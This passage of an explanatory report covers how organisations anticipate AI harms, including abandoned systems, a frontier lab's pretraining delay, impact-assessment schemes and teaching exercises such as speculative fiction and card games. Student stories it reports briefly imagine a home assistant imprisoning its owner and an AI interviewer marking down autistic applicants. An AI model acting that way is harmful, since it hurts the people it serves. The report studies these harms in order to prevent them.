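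The contrast mostly reflects where the cases came from. Journalists and campaigners report systems that have hurt someone, so an incident repository will contain few systems that teams dropped during planning. The survey did include such systems, but it was small and relied on volunteers from professional networks. Neither source can show what share of all AI projects organisations abandon, or when.

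Still, the survey suggests that raising costs early may help someone who wants an organisation to reconsider a system. Critics of Stanford's language model Alpaca had complained about misinformation, but when Stanford took the model down, a university spokesperson gave the cost of running it as a reason. But a harmful system can also be cheap, so cost is not always a useful argument. In one of the 5 cases that went ahead, a respondent had warned that an AI system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

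Most respondents said they had no formal process for deciding whether to build or continue with a system. The decision therefore depended on whether someone happened to raise the question and whether anyone with authority listened.

Stopping a system doesn't always end its use. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many cases from the repository because the system had returned to use or had never been fully withdrawn. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue kept its software for screening job applicants but removed the part that analysed their faces.

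Returning to an abandoned system can be reasonable if the original problem has gone. One organisation in the survey abandoned a chatbot for people applying to public assistance programmes, and might return to it with "better employee bandwidth". But ethical concerns had also contributed to the decision to abandon it, and extra staff might not resolve them. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down what would have to change before they revisit a system. If the benefits office drops the assistant because refusals go out before the post room has scanned the payslips, its note should say so. Otherwise a new director may know only that the supplier's model has improved.

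### Anthropic's delay

An organisation can also postpone a system without giving it up. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a rare public example of a company holding back a system before anything had gone wrong with it.

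StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if one company pauses while its rivals keep working, it may hardly slow the field, even if it loses a good part of its lead.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei has proposed for AI companies in general, would delay it by 126 days. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock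 conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence that long.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay in which Amodei announced the delay a step in the right direction, but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Amodei considers a general pause both infeasible and undesirable, and seems to believe that careful companies and American laws can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. The six-week delay can't settle their main disagreement, which is about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely.

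Slowing the whole field wasn't the main reason Anthropic gave for the delay, though. The six weeks could be worthwhile if they prevent someone from stealing the model, even if no other company slows down. That depends on what Anthropic does before January and whether it would wait longer if security still wasn't good enough.

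## How organisations practise foresight

Most of the people Chappidi and Singh surveyed had no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. Governments and standards bodies now require or recommend several. Canada introduced its Algorithmic Impact Assessment for federal departments in 2019, and the EU's AI Act will require many public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. The voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 includes a "Map" function.

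| Scheme | Who does it | What they have to foresee | By when | Can the result be "do not proceed"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions or parts of them | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they can be reversed | The start of design, and again before launch | No, though a senior official may have to approve the system |
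| EU assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Who is likely to be affected, and the specific harms they risk | Before first use, from December 2027 | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, including from foreseeable misuse | The organisation sets the timing | Only if the organisation has ruled out certain uses |
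| NIST's Map function | Any organisation that chooses to | How likely and how large the benefits and harms are | Before the decision to go ahead | Yes |

### Canada's questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points a system receives places it in one of four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). A department that earns at least 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points can take 15 percent off its risk score.

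Suppose a federal department proposed the benefits assistant and it scored 90 points for risk, or 53 percent, which is Level III. If it also earned 62 mitigation points, its risk score would drop to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is Level II. In the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied in 2024, a person had to make the final decision at Level III, and the department's most senior official had to approve the system. Neither rule applied at Level II. The mitigation points would therefore let the department drop the caseworker's signature, although it's reasonable to reward a department for reducing risks.

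The scoring has two other odd features. Staff who don't know the answer to a question have to choose the lowest-scoring option. This counts against the system on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it makes the system appear safer. If it took six points off the assistant's score of 90, the assistant would be at Level II without any mitigation. The consultation questions are also worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score nothing on them and still qualify for the deduction with the other 67.

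*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a completed Canadian assessment of a tool for reading employee reviews. The assessment began with subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and gave no room to elaborate. It also contained little about why the tool might go wrong, whereas a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would have included a column for causes.

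One advantage of Canada's assessment is that departments must publish the results before launch. The government added this requirement after its third review of the directive, according to its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It amended the directive again in June 2025. For systems at Level II or above, departments must also publish an expert review or a summary of one, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A tenants' adviser could therefore read what the department expected and object before the system launched.

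No score automatically leads to refusal. In the 2024 version, however, a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which could presumably refuse it.

### The EU's assessment, delayed to 2027

Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment has six parts. A city that wanted to use the benefits assistant would have to describe:

- how the assistant fits into the office's procedures;
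- how long and how often the office will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those people risk;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what the office will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The city would then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, and would have to update the assessment if any of these things changed. The article doesn't require the city to consult tenants, and it doesn't set a level of risk at which the city must stop. The supplier has a separate duty to manage the system's risks throughout the system's life.

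These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The rules for systems like the assistant now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One of the standards had appeared by October 2026, well over a year late.

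ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary from a civil-society organisation, reports that some companies wanted to abolish the rights assessment. It survived, and organisations can now refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them. But ECNL warns that suppliers may rush systems to market, because those sold before the deadline are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. The exemption is less generous for systems that public authorities use, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave those authorities until August 2030 to comply.

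A supplier could also argue that the assistant isn't high-risk. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task", and the supplier decides for itself whether its product qualifies. It might say that the assistant merely prepares a caseworker's decision. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns against reading the exemption this broadly. Its example is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help determine where the person comes from. If the software is wrong and nobody corrects it, the person could lose their right to asylum. In the agency's interviews, people sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk.

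New York City's experience suggests that letting organisations decide whether a rule applies to them can make the rule ineffective. Since 2023 the city has required employers to publish a bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools, but employers judge whether their tools count. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers may have broken the law, decided it didn't cover them, or used no such tools, and outsiders could not tell which.

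### Schemes that allow a "no"

NIST's framework is the only one of the four that explicitly leads to a decision about whether to build a system. People who complete the Map function should know enough about the system's context and likely effects to make an "initial go/no-go decision". They estimate the likelihood and size of each effect using similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the team. At a later step, the organisation reconsiders whether development or deployment should proceed. But NIST can't require anyone to use the framework, and a company that uses it can still decide to proceed every time.

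ISO/IEC 42005 also leaves the decision to the organisation. It advises organisations to settle in advance which uses they consider sensitive, which they will restrict and who must approve an assessment. If the benefits office wrote down in January that no AI system may draft a refusal, a manager who wanted a system to draft them in June would have to argue openly for changing the rule. The standard is only guidance, but companies seeking certification under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, must assess the impact of their AI systems.

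In an April 2025 memorandum, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to assess high-impact uses of AI before deployment and to stop any use that doesn't meet minimum safeguards. A senior official can waive the safeguards but must put their name to the exception.

### What the frontier laboratories publish

Companies that develop the most advanced models mostly publish two kinds of document about anticipating risk. One is a framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The other, often called a system card, is a report on a particular model and is released with it. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish both, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident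 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level of ability in one of these areas, the framework requires OpenAI to put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, safeguards are also required during development. However, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

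Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of its next model that November, so a company can pause without a rule requiring it, but nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on it to do so.

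The system cards contain some of the most careful measurements in the field, such as the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed before it released GPT-6 Astra. The laboratories have sometimes written down a harm they decided to accept, as Anthropic did with the biology questions that Claude Fable 5 blocked. But their frameworks cover far less than the methods described earlier. A landlord demanding the benefits assistant's letter from every prospective tenant falls far short of a catastrophe under Californian law, and doesn't fit any of OpenAI's categories. The laboratories could reasonably answer that the city should foresee that harm, but the city can do so only if it carries out an assessment and the laboratory tells it enough about the model.

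### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its possible harms. It accepted 1,898 papers that year, so within a few months thousands of researchers had to write such a statement for the first time.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) analysed a sample of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Researchers had discussed privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, and often proposed ways to reduce harm. The statements differed greatly in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed, as one would expect given the variety of papers. The builder of a face-recognition system can name the people it might hurt, but a researcher who has proved a theorem about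 how fast an algorithm converges may honestly have little to say.

The conference sent some papers to ethics reviewers and, on ethical grounds, rejected four that had otherwise passed review, a very small number next to the 1,898 accepted. These rejections resulted from the ethics review rather than the impact statements. Reviewers weren't supposed to reject a paper merely because its impact statement was poor, so authors had little to gain from writing a good one.

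In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects on society. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022), who collected the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements*, concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and open discussion of the results. Otherwise, authors can satisfy the requirement without considering the effects of their work. When ICML, a rival conference, introduced impact statements in 2024, it offered authors a ready-made text saying that their work had many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This saves theorists from writing a pointless paragraph, but designers of surveillance tools can use the same text.

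### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford University tried a stronger incentive in the same year. Its Ethics and Society Review withheld funding from applicants to a large AI grant programme until they had described their project's risks to society and committed to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines read each statement and could send questions back to the applicants until it was satisfied.

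Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who ran the scheme, evaluated its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, missing stakeholders, misuse and unrepresentative data. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent thought it had influenced the design of their project. Because the survey was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent.

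The figure also comes from the researchers themselves, who may have been generous because a panel of their colleagues had just released their funding. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that hadn't gone through the review. Still, the result is much better than one would expect if the review were a formality. The timing probably helped a great deal, because Stanford's applicants hadn't started their research and could still choose different data, while NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after finishing theirs. The applicants also got a reply to what they wrote. Authors who get no reply have little reason to think harder about their next statement.

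Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programmes.

### Why people who value foresight rarely do it

Kimberly Do, Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers for *"That's important, but..."*. Most thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but few did so. The researchers had no formal process to follow, and academic careers reward people who publish quickly.

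The same gap appears outside universities. The FRA report draws on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. None of the interviewed developers and users of potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also checked for discrimination. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the EU's duty applied, so they show what organisations do voluntarily. Several interviewees were optimistic that the law would help them build better systems.

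Filling in a form takes less time than people suppose, though lack of time is usually the first problem they mention. At ten minutes a question, Canada's 106 questions would take less than 18 hours, while the benefits office spends 25,000 hours a year on applications. The difficulty is that the person filling in the form has a launch date to meet. Research by Michael Madaio and others, cited by Wong and colleagues, found that pressure to ship products quickly discouraged AI practitioners from raising ethical concerns at all.

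Toolkits can make this worse by giving the job to the wrong person. The 27 toolkits that Wong and colleagues reviewed often described fairness as a social problem that needs many kinds of people, then offered technical methods for one engineer to apply alone. An engineer at the supplier can measure whether the assistant refuses cash-paid workers more often than others, but she can't change the post room's ten-day target and may not know it exists. Wong and colleagues want toolkit designers to treat ethics as group work, and to help people involve colleagues and members of the public who have no technical background.

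The people an AI system affects are often left out of these assessments. Tenants, for example, have no say in Canada's score, no guaranteed role in the EU's assessment and no place on a panel of professors. An office that wants them to take part has to pay for their time, explain the system in plain language and consult them before signing the contract. It also has to accept that they may object to the whole system, even if it only wanted help with the wording of a letter.

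### Is it only paperwork?

The evidence so far gives some support to people who dismiss impact assessments as a form to fill in. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, makes the more careful claim that how well assessments work depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries them out. One quick test is whether the assessment was finished before the decision was made. If a benefits office signs its contract in March and finishes its assessment in May, the assessment can hardly have influenced the choice. Another test is whether the assessment changed the plan. One that changed nothing may mean that the plan had no problems, but this is hard to believe when ten assessments in a row change nothing.

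Amsterdam provides the best counterexample, and its system closely resembled the benefits assistant. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes how the city developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city tested the model for bias, brought in outside experts and consulted a council that included people on benefits. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds too often, so the developers adjusted the training data until the difference had nearly gone. When the city tried the model on real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city abandoned the model after spending roughly €500,000.

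Amsterdam's long assessment of Smart Check ended with a decision not to proceed, but the decisive evidence came from the pilot. Everything done on paper beforehand had let the project continue. The council of benefit recipients had opposed Smart Check before the pilot began because it treated applicants as suspects, a problem that no adjustment to the data could have fixed. If the city had accepted that argument, it would have saved most of the money, and no applicants would have been part of the test. But if a city cancelled every project its advisory council opposed, unelected people would be making the decision. The pilot at least gave Amsterdam's officials figures to justify stopping.

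An outside panel can also stop a product before anyone builds it. In 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, recommended against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed not to. Three years later a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced the drones anyway, shortly after a school shooting in Texas. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The 2019 decision didn't last, and in December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

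## How foresight is taught

Universities and companies have begun to teach foresight as a skill, because a box for "specific harms" on a form doesn't help if the person filling it in can't think of any. Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, compares this skill to the issue-spotting that lawyers learn, according to *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist*, Silicon Flatirons' summary of one of her essays.

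A student considering the benefits assistant has to first think of possible consequences, such as a letter that lists a household's debts. She then has to picture how the tenant would see that letter arriving in a shared house, and judge whether this matters more than, for example, a confusing form. Finally, she has to change the design, perhaps by leaving the debts out of the letter.

### The Black Mirror Writers Room

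Fiesler's best-known exercise borrows from *Black Mirror*, a television series that takes present technologies a step further and shows the harm. Klassen and Fiesler (2022), in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, describe how to run it:

1. The instructor compares a few episodes with recent controversies, for students who don't know the series.
2. Small groups each choose a technology or problem, such as algorithmic bias or online harassment.
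3. Each group works out where the technology might go next, what harm could follow, and whose story would show it best.
4. The group writes a short description of the episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix page.
5. The groups present their episodes and discuss a "Light Mirror", meaning what people could do to prevent that future.

For the last step, Mozilla's *The Black Mirror Writers' Room*, a plan for a session with Fiesler, suggests considering regulation, design and social change.

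A group working on the benefits assistant might invent a story about a cleaner with three employers. She learns that the assistant favors people with only one, so she pays a man to pretend to be her boss. For the Light Mirror, the group might propose testing the assistant on tenants with several jobs before launch. The office could run that test next week, even if the story is far-fetched.

In 2018, some scientists objected to a proposal that they write about the possible harms of their research, saying they couldn't know what might happen. Fiesler replied in the magazine How We Get To Next that this was a fair point, and that the uncertainty was the reason to practise speculating.

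Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university instructors who had used the exercise or something similar. The instructors said students enjoyed it, and one liked being able to raise ethics in a machine learning class without lecturing about it. But nobody tested their students, and the instructors probably liked the exercise more than most would, since most of them had publicly said they used it.

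One instructor warned that people who speculate tend to draw on their own lives and can repeat stereotypes. Another worried about asking students to imagine secret police with facial recognition when some might come from countries where such police already exist. None of the specific stories the instructors described involved race. The results may depend on who takes part. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) ran workshops that drew on Afrofuturist design, and participants used their episodes both to criticise existing systems and to imagine better ones.

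### Judgment Call

In Judgment Call, a card game from Microsoft, players write reviews of a product from the perspective of people it might affect. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game* divides these people into direct stakeholders, who use the product, indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it, and excluded stakeholders, who can't use it. IoF2020's *Review Break*, an adaptation for farming and food, gives the fullest rules. It is for three to eight players and takes 60 to 90 minutes.

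The team picks a product and lists its stakeholders. Each player draws a stakeholder card, a card with a rating from one to five stars, and a card with a value such as privacy. The player then writes a product review of at least four lines that fits all three cards. After two or three rounds, someone shuffles the reviews and the players take turns reading them aloud. They discuss the concerns that keep coming up, decide what to do next, and can pass the reviews to the product's developers.

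For the benefits assistant, extracts from the reviews might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Rating | Value | From the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate of a tenant | 1 star | Privacy | "I opened the wrong envelope, and now I know what she owes her sister." |
| Forger | 5 stars | Reliability | "It accepted my tenancy agreement. The old caseworker used to phone the landlord." |
| Tenant without a smartphone | 2 stars | Inclusion | "The library has one scanner, and it closes before I finish work." |
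| Caseworker | 4 stars | Accountability | "My queue has never been shorter. I just hope nobody asks me about number 43." |

Drawing the cards at random makes players take positions they wouldn't have chosen. Few teams would think to ask what a delighted forger would write, but doing so helps them notice a safeguard that the office is about to lose.

The players are still guessing, though, and Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* warns that the game is no substitute for research with real users. It also offers a "community jury", in which people the product would affect spend at least an hour and a half to three hours with the team making it. A real tenant could tell the office that the library scanner has been broken since March.

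### The Envisioning Cards

The Envisioning Cards come from the laboratory of Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the 1996 article on bias in computer systems. The second edition, *Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024), is free to download and has 42 cards. They cover five themes: stakeholders, time, values, pervasiveness (what happens as use spreads) and "multi-lifespan" (effects that outlast the people who made the system).

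According to UXP2's *Envisioning Cards*, a team can draw one card at a time and do the activity on it, or choose the cards that suit its project and keep them on display. TH Köln's *Design Methodology* describes a class in which each group had to take at least one card from each of four themes, so no group could work only on the theme it found easiest.

A card on pervasiveness might lead the benefits office to ask what would happen if every city bought the same assistant. At present, a family that one city wrongly refuses can move and apply to another, where a different caseworker may read the payslips correctly. If both cities used the same assistant, the second could refuse the family because of the same mistake. Someone analysing a single office would be unlikely to find this problem.

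CSIRO's *Envisioning Card* lists two drawbacks: the results can reflect the biases of the people using the cards, and the method is hard to scale to large teams or complex AI systems.

### Ethics inside technical courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme puts short ethics modules into computer science courses. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, explain that even students who cared about ethics quickly forgot it when they had a technical problem to solve. A philosopher, usually a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow, works with the professor to choose a topic, teaches one or two classes and sets an assignment. The pilot ran for three semesters from 2017 and included fourteen courses. In the machine learning course, students had to design a hiring algorithm that reduced unequal outcomes between groups, and defend their choices.

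One class activity, from Embedded EthiCS (2023), starts with a fatal accident. Students receive part of a causal chain that runs from the theory of machine learning, through its use in self-driving cars, to a car that kills a pedestrian. They then answer three questions:

- Is anyone missing from the chain?
- Who is responsible for the death, and why?
- Who has a responsibility to prevent such deaths in future, and why?

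The same questions work for the benefits assistant. Someone drawing a chain from the supplier to the caseworker to a wrongly refused family would probably leave out the post room, and the first question gives them a reason to add it.

Other modules also teach students to evaluate and design technology. In one from Embedded EthiCS (2023), students decide whether a technology's harms are proportionate to its benefits, and then whether anyone should build it. A module on programming languages from Embedded EthiCS (2024) teaches students to work out who has a stake in a piece of software and what ethical requirements it should therefore meet.

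Not all students take the programme seriously. Lattman, in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, describes a 2023 lecture that about 50 of nearly 200 enrolled students attended. The assignment was a 400-word essay on what a software engineer should do if she can reasonably foresee that a design will cause harm. Lattman wrote that she wouldn't choose that design, and thought any decent person would say the same. She had learned what "responsible" means, but no tools for foreseeing harm. The essay tests only what an engineer should do once she can foresee a harm. A better assignment would give students a design and ask them to identify the harm it could cause.

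### A toolkit for the concept stage

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for professional designers who are still deciding what to make. It has three parts: a library of eight things AI can do, such as detect or forecast; 24 cards on values and the harms that threaten them; and a map on which designers place ideas between two values that may conflict. The researchers left out an AI helper because they wanted designers to do the judging themselves.

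Thirty designers first watched videos of an early version. They rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7, but their likelihood of using it at only 5.57. Twenty-six were put off by having to leave their usual software, so the researchers moved the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. They also removed sliders for scoring values after 21 designers questioned what the numbers meant.

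Twelve designers then used the new version in sessions of about 90 minutes, half of which they spent designing. Each invented an AI product either to support students' well-being or to help city residents feel connected. One had sketched a feature that suggested breaks when it detected stress. After placing the autonomy card beside the creativity card, the designer realised that the feature took the decision away from the student, and restructured it. Another had given every resident a personalised neighbourhood feed, then worried that neighbours would no longer see the same view of their neighbourhood, and added a shared feed. Eleven of the 12 devised specific features to support their values only after using the cards.

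This study recorded changes to designs, which most teaching studies do not. But it had no comparison group, and the instructions had already told designers to focus on values such as autonomy or inclusivity. Some might have changed their ideas anyway after talking them through with someone for 45 minutes.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who saw harm cards in the first ten minutes made more major revisions than those who saw them later, an average of 3.26 compared with 1.84. The researchers did not assign designers to these groups at random, so the more reflective ones may have picked up the cards sooner. No group of 12 or fewer people can average 3.26 or 1.84 if each person makes a whole number of revisions, so either the researchers counted revisions some other way or the figures contain a mistake.

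### Confidence, ability and behaviour

Most evaluations of this teaching measure what students think of the subject and of themselves. In Harvard's pilot, more than 80 percent of the students surveyed in each course found the ethics session interesting. A University of Toronto study used a control group, comparing 217 students who had two ethics modules in a programming course with 624 who didn't, according to *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*. Students who had the modules reported greater interest in ethical issues and more confidence in dealing with them. But the researchers hadn't assigned students to the groups at random, and the groups differed demographically.

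Other studies point the same way:

- *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive effects on students' attitudes and motivation at Northeastern University, from modules of at most two class periods.
- *The AI Policy Module* (2025) found that students were more concerned about AI's ethical impact after a module, and more confident about discussing regulation.
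- Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) asked students in three courses about their confidence with ethics topics and whether the topics belonged in the curriculum.

None of these results shows that students became better at finding harms. A student who names the same four harms before and after a module may still feel more confident, and could then be less likely to ask a tenant what she has missed. The Toronto researchers deferred studying students' ability to identify issues in specific cases.

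Outside the classroom, there is a little evidence that people became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, the tool based on incident reports. A course could run a similar test by asking students to list the possible harms of one unfamiliar system before a module and another after it. A second class would do the same without taking the module, and someone would score the lists without knowing which class wrote them.

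The best evidence on behaviour at work is a 2024 Toronto study of students who had gone on to industry or research placements. The researchers looked at whether the modules had led students to learn more about ethics and helped them recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. According to the abstract in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, modules can have this kind of effect, but further assessment is needed. The evidence is partly self-reported, and a student who reports more issues may just have had a more troubling job. The researchers also didn't follow products to see whether the students had prevented any harm.

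An earlier Toronto study found that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to keep students' attitudes and confidence high. That matters to the University of Toronto, which reports more than 8,000 computer science enrolments in courses with such modules in 2023–24. But students may need more practice to find harms than to feel confident that they can.

### Does dark fiction hide dull harms?

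Students who learn foresight from *Black Mirror* might look for tyrants and runaway machines and miss mundane problems, such as a ten-day scanning target that allows a refusal to go out before the post room has scanned a payslip. Some of the stories that instructors described were dramatic, such as one about a home assistant that imprisons its owner. Galdon, Hall and Wang (2019), in *Anticipatory design*, warn that speculative design is hard to control and often ends in "pop futurism", superficial ideas that appeal to the media.

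In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2018), Fiesler replies that practice in thinking about technology someone else might build in 50 years also prepares students to think about what they build now. This is plausible, but none of the evaluations above tested it.

Serious harms often result from ordinary design decisions. In one student story, an autistic applicant can't get any job because an AI interviewer marks applicants down for not making eye contact. A designer could change what the system measures. *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a real case that Embedded EthiCS teachers saw as a learning opportunity. In San Francisco in 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car. The car dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a collision.

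Instructors could also ban villains and malfunctions from the assignment, and ask for an episode in which everyone does their job and a family still loses its benefit. Students would then have to learn how the office works, and a hazard analysis would be a natural next step. Fiction seems a good way to get reluctant students started, but a poor choice as the only method they learn.

### What can one employee do?

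Lattman doubts that ignorance is the main problem, and gives the example of a website Mark Zuckerberg built before Facebook, on which Harvard students rated one another's looks. Zuckerberg later wrote that he had understood parts of it were "a little sketchy", but he built it anyway. Work can also undo what a course has taught. Greg Rulifson and Angela Bielefeldt found that internships and technical courses narrowed some engineering students' sense of social responsibility and made company loyalty more important to some of them.

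Alison Simmons, who co-directs Embedded EthiCS, told Lattman that the test will be the work students do in industry, which will take time to measure. That's reasonable, but there are no results yet to answer the objection.

The objection is strongest when preventing a harm would cost the employer money or delay a launch. But many fixes take little money or time. Taking the debts out of the letters would take the benefits office an afternoon, but someone has to think of the flatmate first. Training can help people do that even if their incentives don't change.

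When fixes are expensive, employers have to change as well. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), a case study of Microsoft, recommends judging employees' performance partly by the company's principles for ethical technology, alongside using tools such as the game Judgment Call. Companies would need to reward changes to products, or employees could get credit just for playing the game.

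Courses could also teach students how to object. Lattman wrote that she wouldn't know whether to refuse, protest or quit if a manager told her to build something harmful. One Harvard module came close to rehearsing this by having students play developers deciding whether to redesign their company's website for people with disabilities, even if they had to do the work in their own time. An instructor could add to the exercise a manager who has set a launch date, and have students practise asking for two more weeks.
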